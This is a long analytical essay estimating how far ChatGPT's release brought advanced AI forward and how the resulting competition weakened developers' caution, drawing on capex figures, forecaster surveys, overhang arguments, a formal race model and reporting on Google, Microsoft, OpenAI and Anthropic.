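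If the money was coming anyway, the speed-up should be no longer than the wake-up delay (w). Participants in a later discussion disagreed about this. One argued that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by at least as many months, because the effects compound: more investment and talent arrive earlier, demand for chips rises earlier, and AI starts helping with AI research earlier.

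Another participant replied that all of those things were almost certain to happen before advanced AI arrived, so moving each of them forward by three months couldn't bring advanced AI forward by more than three months. This seems right even if progress feeds on itself, because starting the same process three months earlier makes it end three months earlier. The speed-up can exceed three months only if the release also changes the process, for example by permanently bringing in a competitor who would otherwise have stayed out. Habryka had this in mind when he worried about Google and Microsoft both racing towards AGI. It's possible, but it needs separate evidence.

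The same participant gave several reasons to expect a speed-up shorter than the delay. Research would have continued between November 2022 and the release of GPT-4, and the companies doing most of it already had enough money to work at close to full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. If investors respond to how capable the best available model is, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4 comes out on the same day. But if they needed time to act after the hype began, starting it earlier would bring in money earlier by about the same amount of time. The participant guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

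In the GPT-4 baseline, where w is about 3.4 months, this argument implies a speed-up of zero to fifteen weeks. Christiano's one to four weeks and Habryka's eight weeks are within that range. Habryka's sixteen weeks is slightly too long, unless the release changed the course of the race as well as when it started.

### Spending since 2022

The sums have since become far larger. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $410 billion on capex in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) described the 2026 figure as a maximum, so it was the top of the companies' range at the time. That figure has held up fairly well. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) counted more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and put the companies' full-year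 guidance at $720–740 billion.

These totals are imprecise. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026) repeats the $410 billion figure for 2025, but its table of the four companies adds up to only $360 billion. Companies define capex differently, and only some include leased equipment. The totals also include spending on things other than AI. AWS accounted for only 64% of Amazon's capex in 2024, according to Platformonomics, and Amazon's retail business also needs buildings and equipment. Epoch AI notes that companies broadly attribute the growth to AI but don't disclose how much they spend on it.

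Habryka's $10 billion would be about 2.4% of the four companies' capex in 2025, and 1.4% of the $725 billion planned for 2026. If it was a one-time increase, it would hardly matter now. But Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks assumed a lasting increase of 2–5%. If the release still accounts for 2–5% of spending, that would be $8–21 billion in 2025 and $15–36 billion in 2026. These amounts would be higher if the share has grown.

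Industry analysts often connect the data-centre boom to ChatGPT. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, told CIO Dive that spending and new capacity had ballooned since the launch. The firm's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reported that quarterly capex at the largest data-centre operators had grown by almost 180% in three years, to $142 billion. This evidence rests only on timing, which fits GPT-4 just as well, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* dates the same boom from GPT-4. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT so closely that yearly totals can't separate their effects.

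The spending trend before ChatGPT's release gives a rough idea of how much later spending needs another explanation. In Vanguard's totals, spending rose about 28% a year, from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022. At that rate it would have reached about $334 billion in 2025. It actually reached $416 billion, so about 20% of that year's spending was above the trend. Spending was below the trend in 2023 and 2024, however, and the total for 2023 to 2025 was only about 2% above it. If the four companies spend $725 billion in 2026, about 40% of that will be above the trend.

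This test is crude because it uses three years of data from a pandemic, when demand for online services was unusually high. Without an AI boom, spending might have stayed at its low 2023 level, in which case AI accounts for more than 20% of the 2025 total. But the excess includes the effect of every AI product since 2022, and ChatGPT's first release accounts for only part of it. Attributing 20% of 2025 spending to that release alone therefore looks generous, and 5% looks possible.

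### If the release explains 5%, 20% or 50%

A share of spending can be turned into a speed-up with a few assumptions:

- The release accounts for the same share of spending every year until advanced AI arrives.
- Spending grows by 72% a year with or without the release. That is the rate Epoch AI found for five large companies (the usual four and Oracle) between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025.
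- Half of the progress towards advanced AI comes from growth in spending. The other half comes from better methods and cheaper chips, which the release doesn't affect.

If the release explains a share s of spending, then without it the companies would have spent only 1 − s times as much. With growth of g a year, they would reach any given level of spending later by

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(1 + g) years.

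For a share of 20%, this is the time spending takes to grow from 80 to 100, about 4.9 months. Only half of progress depends on spending in this model, so the speed-up is half that, about 2.5 months.

| Share due to the release | Part of $410 billion (2025) | Part of $725 billion (2026) | Spending moved forward by | Speed-up (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21 billion | $36 billion | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
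| 20% | $82 billion | $145 billion | 4.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | $205 billion | $363 billion | 15.3 months | 7.7 months |

For small shares, the model's results are close to Christiano's. A share of 2–5% gives a speed-up of about 1 to 2.5 weeks, compared with his estimate of 1 to 2 weeks. His conversion from share to speed-up was therefore reasonable, but the share he applied it to remains uncertain.

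The 50% row is hard to defend for the release alone. By Vanguard's figures, capex rose by $257 billion between 2022 and 2025, and half of the 2025 total is $208 billion. Attributing half of 2025 spending to ChatGPT therefore means attributing about four-fifths of the growth since 2022 to it. It would also mean that the release moved spending forward by more than fifteen months, even though GPT-4 came out less than four months later.

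We can also work backward from each baseline to the share of spending due to the release. If the release moved all spending forward by 3.4 months, as it might have in the GPT-4 baseline, it would account for about 14% of spending in any year. With six months, as in the rival baseline, the share is about 24%. Both shares are roughly the size of the 2025 excess over the old spending trend, although the two methods have little in common and the agreement may be luck. Advanced AI would arrive 1.7 months sooner in the GPT-4 baseline and 3 months sooner in the rival one.

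These results are fairly sensitive to the assumptions. Vanguard's totals grew by only about 38% a year between 2022 and 2025, a period that includes the flat first year. At that rate, a 20% share of spending for the release moves spending forward by 8.3 months instead of 4.9, and the speed-up rises to about 4.2 months. The assumption that half of progress depends on spending is also only a guess. If extra money brings in researchers who find better methods sooner, the fraction is higher and the speed-up is larger. The speed-up is smaller if most of the new chips serve customers, or if the release's share of spending falls as other products take over.

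An estimate that the release itself sped up advanced AI by one week to three months seems reasonable. The low end is Christiano's estimate, and the high end assumes that a rival would have taken six months to replace ChatGPT. Most of Habryka's range fits within this, but he also gives a small chance of a much larger effect. Spending trends can't confirm or rule out that larger effect, because it depends on whether Google and Microsoft would have started racing without the release.

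### Why forecasts can't measure the speed-up

Some people cite experts' forecasts as evidence of a much larger speed-up, because the forecast dates moved years closer. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the combined answers of 738 researchers gave a 50% chance by about 2060. In October 2023, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047, about thirteen years earlier.

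The thirteen-year shift in forecasts can't be treated as the speed-up, because a forecast can change without AI arriving any sooner. ChatGPT showed many people what language models could already do. A researcher who had underestimated them would have brought their forecast forward even if the release had no effect on investment.

People who already knew the models well had less to learn from ChatGPT. In a forum thread called *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, one participant understood that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user. Another agreed and said the main difference was the increase in public attention. For someone like that, the best reason to expect advanced AI sooner was other people's reaction to the release, which is much closer to a real speed-up than a change in what one person knows about the models. The surveys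 can't separate researchers who had learned something about the models from those who had learned something about investors.

The surveys also have no comparison group of researchers who never saw ChatGPT. By October 2023, respondents had seen GPT-4, Claude, Bard and a year of headlines as well, any of which could have changed their minds. The survey AI Impacts published in 2026 has the same problem, because its respondents had seen these products too.

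Even without the release, these forecasts would be poorly suited to measuring a shift of weeks or months. An earlier AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave 2061, and the date moved by only about a year over the next six years, even though GPT-3 arrived in that time. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task. Their combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the answer for tasks, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement.

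## Judging how much of an early speed-up lasts

The estimate that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one week to three months rests partly on a guess that half of progress depends on spending. In February 2023, Christiano also reached one-half, using a more general argument. He argued that an early advance uses up easy gains and leaves fewer for later, so part of the lead disappears before advanced AI arrives.

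### Using up the easy gains

The argument starts from the overhang, which at any moment includes methods that would work if anyone tried them and chips that companies could afford but haven't bought. A striking product gets people to work through this backlog sooner, so progress speeds up at first. The remaining gains are harder, and many depend on things that take time regardless, such as designing a new chip or training a new researcher. Without the product, developers would still have the easy gains ahead of them, so they could partly catch up to where the product would have put them.

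Christiano gave an estimate in a reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture that criticised his views. He found it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring the end point forward by half a year. Investment, chips, products and the supply of skilled people all contribute to progress. Better-looking AI speeds up each of them by less than a year, because each takes time of its own. He was confident that faster progress now means slower progress later, but much less sure how much slower.

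He also guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world would have reached its early-2023 level of AI in about 2018. GPT-3 actually came out in 2020, so a lead of ten years would have shrunk to about five. He expected the lead to keep shrinking, because researchers would already have made the easiest improvements and would already be paying for bigger training runs.

Another reason he cared about the size of training runs was that companies that hold back now can scale up faster later, from a lower starting point. He thought the world would be significantly better off if the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A rich company could decide to follow a $1 billion run with one ten times bigger, but few could do that after a $10 billion run.

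How much of a lead lasts should also depend on what the release brought forward. Christiano thought it was a particularly poor reason for progress to be slow that people hadn't thought of RLHF, because the method is fairly obvious and developers can adopt it quickly once they want it. The same is true of a chat window, but a data centre takes longer to build.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published three months after it released ChatGPT. The statement recommended a gradual transition, in which the company releases increasingly strong systems so that people and institutions can adapt while the stakes are low. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman*, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, where takeoff is the period between the first AGI and much more powerful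 successors. They expected shorter timelines to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

Christiano was estimating when advanced AI arrives, whereas the OpenAI passage is about how fast AI progresses afterwards. OpenAI could therefore be right about takeoff even if ChatGPT's speed-up lasts in full.

Readers on LessWrong weren't sure what the passage meant. One pointed out that if AGI came soon, companies would still be using far less computing power than they could afford, which sounds like a large overhang. Another suggested that OpenAI was imagining a delay. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that someone could then run it on a small cluster, or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this but distinguished ten years of steady work from ten years of idleness, because unused hardware accumulates only if people stop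 working. Without ChatGPT, work would have been close to steady, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all training models in 2022. Releasing ChatGPT could therefore have avoided at most a few months' worth of unused hardware.

Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) reconstructs the longer argument he suspected OpenAI had in mind. The argument assumes that people can cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not one of IQ 1000, so they want as long as possible between the two. If researchers work hard now, they will find most of the efficient methods early, and computing power will limit further progress. Computing power grows slowly and visibly, since a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion. If researchers hold back, the IQ 200 system may find the missing methods itself and improve quickly on the hardware it already has.

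Alexander doubted the plan would work. It would work only if using up time now gains time later and the companies hurrying today become careful at the end. He noted that a company that believed in gradual adaptation would release one system, wait for society to adjust, and then release the next. But OpenAI helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT.

### If computing power or ideas set the date

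The commenter who thought OpenAI had brought AGI three to seven years closer described two extreme cases, stressing that neither is true. In one, the date AGI arrives depends only on when computing power becomes cheap enough. OpenAI's early products then don't bring AGI any closer, and they give researchers something to study and the public some warning.

In the other, only new ideas matter, and they arrive roughly in sequence. The transformer, RLHF and the decision to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 are each one step. A step taken a year early brings every later step forward by a year, so the whole speed-up lasts.

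Leaving home an hour early gets you there an hour early if you can drive the whole way, but it gains you nothing if you have to wait for a noon ferry. The commenter thought AI development was closer to the uninterrupted drive, which is largely why they judged OpenAI so harshly.

A simple model covers everything between these cases. Suppose the release gives some sources of progress a head start of h months and leaves the others unchanged. If the sources it helps provide a share s of each year's progress, advanced AI arrives s × h months sooner. The computing case is s = 0, the ideas case is s = 1, and Christiano's estimate is s = 0.5. The head start can't be much longer than the wake-up delay (w), so the two baselines for judging the release give these speed-ups:

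| Share of the head start that lasts | GPT-4 causes the wake-up (w = 3.4 months) | A rival releases first (w = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| None (computing power sets the date) | 0 | 0 |
| Half (Christiano) | 1.7 months | 3 months |
| All (ideas set the date) | 3.4 months | 6 months |

The middle row matches the speed-ups calculated from spending only because both calculations assume that half of the early speed-up lasts. Halving those results again would apply the same discount twice. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks needs no further discount either, because it was already an estimate of how much later AGI would arrive without the release.

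Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* provides some evidence about s. It separates gains due to more computing power from those due to better software, and finds that developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. If they also use about four times as much computing power each year, software provides ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4), or 56%, of the progress. That rules out both extremes, though it doesn't measure what ChatGPT sped up. The release also increased sales of chips, which researchers need to test new software.

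Christiano guessed in the same discussion that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what shortens timelines. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. If ChatGPT had sped up only research, less than 30% of the speed-up would last, by his estimate. But ChatGPT also gave companies experience with a mass product and attracted people and money, so the lasting share should be higher.

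### Arguments that more of the lead lasts

The Conjecture post argued that an overhang can't be removed harmlessly, because getting more out of existing models is itself progress in capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the post, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and the delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the trick became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

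Later events support him on the delay, though the trick turned out to be important. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through problems at length. By then chain-of-thought prompting had been public for more than two years, so secrecy can't have held them up for most of that time.

The post also argued that early gains compound, illustrating this with an exponential curve that a "small increase" pushes upwards. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments that the increase on the graph would bring catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time remaining. If capability C grows in proportion to itself (dC/dt = kC), a one-year advance brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year. The post's authors countered that $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20% a year, becomes far more than $2 billion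 in ten years. It becomes $12.4 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money is still the same share of the total.

Shah's correction refutes the claim that a lead grows, but it doesn't support Christiano's claim that a lead shrinks. If progress is purely exponential, the whole lead lasts. For Christiano to be right, some sources of progress must advance at a pace the early speed-up doesn't change, or the easy gains must run out.

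His argument also requires that somebody would soon have made the easy gains anyway. If nobody else would have made a gain, the speed-up from it lasts. Writers at Conjecture denied that the field was bound to end up with large, general language models. It could have pursued symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, or divided problems among many small networks. However, they thought the field's direction was settled once GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn attention to scaling, at least two years before ChatGPT. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to OpenAI's whole history than to the release of ChatGPT.

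Another participant argued that closing an overhang early would clearly do no harm if someone was almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early had no effect on what came after. The second condition fails if, for instance, an impressive demonstration leads people to spend more, or having longer to experiment leads to new discoveries. In the GPT-4 baseline, ChatGPT meets the first condition because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. It fails the second because rivals and investors plainly did respond, so a lasting share of zero is very unlikely.

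A participant from AI Impacts offered the only data in the discussion, from preliminary and unpublished work. The group compared two accounts of how technologies improve. In the first, an underlying trend depends only on the date, and an unusually large advance is due to luck and doesn't affect later progress. In the second, there is no such trend. Advances of random size arrive at random times and add up, so a large one brings every later milestone closer. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which suggests that an early speed-up lasts.

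This is only weak evidence against Christiano. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. Most of the technologies were still growing exponentially, so the data would provide little evidence about what happens when easy gains run out. The participant's best guess was still that Christiano was right, and that each advance uses up part of a limited stock.

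### Progress since the release

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. These scores offer a rough check on whether an early speed-up lasted. If ChatGPT had used up easy gains on a large scale, we might expect the scores to show a burst of progress in 2023 and then a slowdown.

Epoch AI's score for the best model hardly moved for almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus, the next model to take the lead, in February 2024. This looks like a pause after the jump to GPT-4, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT didn't cause that jump. The pause may also be partly an illusion, since the 90% interval for each score is about seven to nine points wide.

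Progress then sped up, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Since September 2024 the best score has risen linearly at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The rise has not slowed. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

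Other measures show broadly the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the length of tasks AI can complete. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, which looks more like the arrival of a new method than steady compounding.

So nobody can point to a slowdown after ChatGPT as evidence that the lead is shrinking. But Christiano's claim compares actual progress with the baseline, where reasoning models might also have arrived and progress might have sped up even more. At 15 points a year, a lead of 3.4 months is worth about 4 points. The baseline would make up half of that in four years if it gained about half a point a year more than the real world did. The index couldn't detect so small a difference even if someone could observe the baseline.

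There are also doubts about the acceleration itself. Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for models from before 2023, which the earlier, slower trend depends on. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. The same measurement flaw could make both the index and the task-length measure seem to accelerate. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the acceleration is real but temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. If he is right, they are using up an overhang now, and progress will slow later.

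### Whether the build-out removed an overhang

Before 2023, the largest technology companies could have afforded many more AI chips than they bought. The build-out of chips and data centres since then may have used up this financial overhang. In that case, companies in the baseline would have started expanding later and from a lower level, but they would have expanded faster, and much of the lead would have vanished. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and more slowly afterwards, which fits this account. Capital spending fits it less well, because it was still rising further above its old trend in 2026.

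The build-out can also create an overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for OpenAI's position, but it warns that sudden increases in funding for computing power could make the supply jump. The excitement over ChatGPT may have caused such an increase. Somebody could also use each extra data centre to scale up the next good idea quickly. When Altman sought money for chip manufacturing, a reader on LessWrong asked why anyone worried about a compute overhang would want to produce more chips.

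Some of the demand for computing power is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that the company had understood the importance of computing power by around 2017 and had sought far more of it as a result. But most of the money to pay for computers on that scale came after ChatGPT's release.

The computing case's main assumption, that computing power grows on its own schedule, fails if the wake-up caused much of the build-out. Data centres and chip factories take so long to build that a company starting six months late can't easily make up the time. Christiano's one-half is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for the release as a whole, but more than half of the head start in construction probably lasts. If all of the head start lasted, the upper end of the speed-up would rise from three months to six.

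## Estimating what competition did to caution

Suppose advanced AI arrives in May 2032 whatever happens, and three weeks before launch the company building it gets a worrying test result. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the company can stop and investigate. If the rival is two months behind, the company may lose its lead by stopping, so its managers have a reason to explain the result away. AI arrives on the same date in both cases, so the speed-up (D) doesn't capture the difference, and the assessment needs a separate entry for racing.

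That entry covers lost caution, meaning how much developers test and whether they can still stop when a test goes badly. Any time lost because racing brings the arrival date forward belongs in D. Habryka gave a small chance of a huge effect from racing, but that effect was on timing, so including it here would count it twice.

### A race in which teams trade caution for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

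How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). When e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

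s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least as large as en.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that to 67%. The teams gain nothing by cutting safety, because they all cut it by the same amount and each is as likely to win as if none had. If two teams halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

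Disaster is more likely when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e. For the two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

A hugely popular product could affect all of these quantities at once by drawing in more teams, making established companies more afraid of losing, and showing everybody how good the leader's technology is. The model assumes a single race with a single winner and no agreements between teams, so its percentages aren't forecasts. Extra teams don't always add risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak and desperate one wins.

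LessWrong users raised two further complications with the model. An unsafe system may also work badly, so developers have a selfish reason to take some care. A government regulator could also change the teams' incentives. Critch hoped that the wake-up from ChatGPT would lead to such regulation, so the release could have both reduced caution through competition and increased it through regulation.

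### What Google and Microsoft did

Google had been holding its chatbots back. In 2020 it considered one of them, Meena, too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today. PPC Land reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google perhaps had a higher bar for what it would release.

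During Google's "code red" in December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that the company had reassigned teams to develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Some came from Trust and Safety, which normally works on preventing harm. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a meeting of the executive council that reviewed advanced technology that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, who ran the company's Responsible Innovation group, was at the meeting. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

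Google also changed its standards. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored products for readiness in several categories, and Gennai said at a meeting in December that 80% or 85% on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, rather than 99%. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. Employees said Google's leaders had also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

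Pichai set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", and Google said in a company presentation that it planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

Bard went through this process in early 2023. One employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February an employee asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the matter, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

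Gennai disputed this account. She told the New York Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had added risks to their document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and required stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Whoever is right about the document, two people whose job was to find risks wanted to stop the launch, and Google went ahead the same month.

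The clearest sign of haste at Microsoft is an email that Sam Schillace, a technology executive, sent in March 2023. He wrote that worrying about problems Microsoft could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. Microsoft had launched its Bing chatbot in February, and in mid-March it laid off what was left of its Ethics and Society team. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

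Employees at Meta circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's security and technology research centre, CSET, concluded that ChatGPT's release had created urgency and led rivals to speed up or bypass internal review. This criticism did not come from a competitor, as one of the report's authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. But the report's subject was how companies and governments can make their promises believable, and it discussed ChatGPT as part of a case study, comparing the release with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. It said only that ChatGPT "appeared to spur" frantic corner-cutting, which is an expert reading of events, and did not measure how much less testing companies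 did. The recordings, emails and employee accounts in the press are stronger evidence, though they describe only a few companies over a few months.

### What kind of caution gave way

The objections that Google overrode in 2023 were about false, biased or dangerous answers. A chatbot that gives bad scuba diving advice can get somebody killed, but it can't escape human control. Accepting a fairness score of 85% doesn't by itself make a later catastrophe more likely.

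Some of the earlier caution also had little to do with safety. Google employees complained that the company never turned its best AI into products because it feared bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google had no strong business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its main business. She thought the people who warned of harm had never had any power to lose, saying, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta had made BlenderBot boring by making it safe, for example by having it change the subject when users asked about religion.

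Not every rule relaxed in 2023 should therefore count as lost protection against advanced AI. How these companies behave under pressure matters more. Google, for example, kept its launch schedule and lowered its standard, and managers at these companies will face similar choices about stronger systems.

Something similar happened two years later with a more relevant safeguard, public reporting on model safety. Google had promised, under a G7 code and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish what its advanced models could do and where they were unsafe. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document meant to contain this information. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, but outsiders had no way to check.

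### Whether the release caused the haste

Microsoft was already hurrying before ChatGPT's release. Ethicists and other employees raised concerns about its planned chatbot in roughly May 2022. That summer, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. ChatGPT may have made the months after its release more frantic, but it can't have caused these earlier decisions.

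Google's record is also mixed. It had pushed out Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, by February 2021, which more than a dozen current and former employees called a turning point for ethics work there. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher publish a paper critical of large models. But the case that ChatGPT's release caused Google's haste is strong, because the reassigned teams, the fast-track review and the lower thresholds all followed within weeks, and employees and executives named ChatGPT as the reason.

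OpenAI was racing as well. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that OpenAI's staff got an unexpected assignment in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly. According to Willison's summary of that column, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, published around June 2026, four people familiar with the matter said that Altman heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, which came out two weeks later. A LessWrong commenter had given about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

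The two reports agree on the dates. They support the commenter's suspicion about timing more than the idea that ChatGPT existed because of Claude, since OpenAI had been testing a chatbot and had nearly dropped it.

If the sources are right, Anthropic helped set off the release it had hoped to avoid causing, just by having a chatbot that others heard about. This resembles the race model's result that knowing a rival's capability increases risk. Another commenter ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: not building a system, building it in secret, building it and letting competitors find out, showing it off, and releasing it. On this ranking, Anthropic did some harm, but less than OpenAI, whose release alarmed Google.

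### Starting a race or bringing it forward

Pichai said in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He has an obvious motive to say Google was close, but his estimate fits the rival baseline, in which the wake-up delay (w) is about six months. Together with Microsoft's plans and OpenAI's fear of Anthropic, it suggests that a race would have started without ChatGPT, only later.

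The release makes the race w − D months longer, because without it the race would begin w months later and advanced AI would arrive D months later. If half of the head start lasts, that is 1.7 months in the GPT-4 baseline and 3 months in the rival baseline. Critch's side counts these same months as extra time for society to respond after the wake-up, and his critics can just as fairly count them as extra time for companies to race.

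If ChatGPT only added a few months of racing in 2023, that wouldn't matter much, because the systems were weak. The danger is greatest when a developer has to decide whether a very powerful system is safe enough to train further or release. By then, developers would have been racing for years even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release does lasting harm only if it makes them less careful at that point than they would otherwise have been.

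Google's leaders may have learned from ChatGPT that the public forgives a flawed "experiment", which they might not have learned from a launch planned at their own pace. A small company's sudden success may also have frightened Google more than a slower challenge would have. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, spoke of "toxic competition" and "a race to the bottom". If lower standards do spread from company to company, an early drop in caution could persist.

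But newer shocks keep replacing the one ChatGPT caused. In December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" because Google's Gemini 3 was gaining on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised a new reasoning model within a week, and that OpenAI couldn't slow down while it hoped to raise another $100 billion. Little of this pressure from Gemini 3 and fundraising depended on whether the public first saw a good chatbot in November 2022 or in March 2023.

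### Promises and pauses in 2026

Competition weakened an important promise in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models grow stronger. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the version of the race model with public information, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It is also stronger evidence about racing than Bard's launch, because the promise concerned dangerous capabilities and came from a company founded on caution.

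Two months later, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, though it published a 244-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, selected partners got access so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity for safety, but it kept its technical position because it had still built the model. Withholding a release is easier for a company in a race than pausing development.

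Outside pressure grew too. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that officials made this request about GPT-5.6 on security grounds. Officials were now involved in decisions that OpenAI had made alone in 2022, although a request is much weaker than a law and companies were confused about what the government wanted to review.

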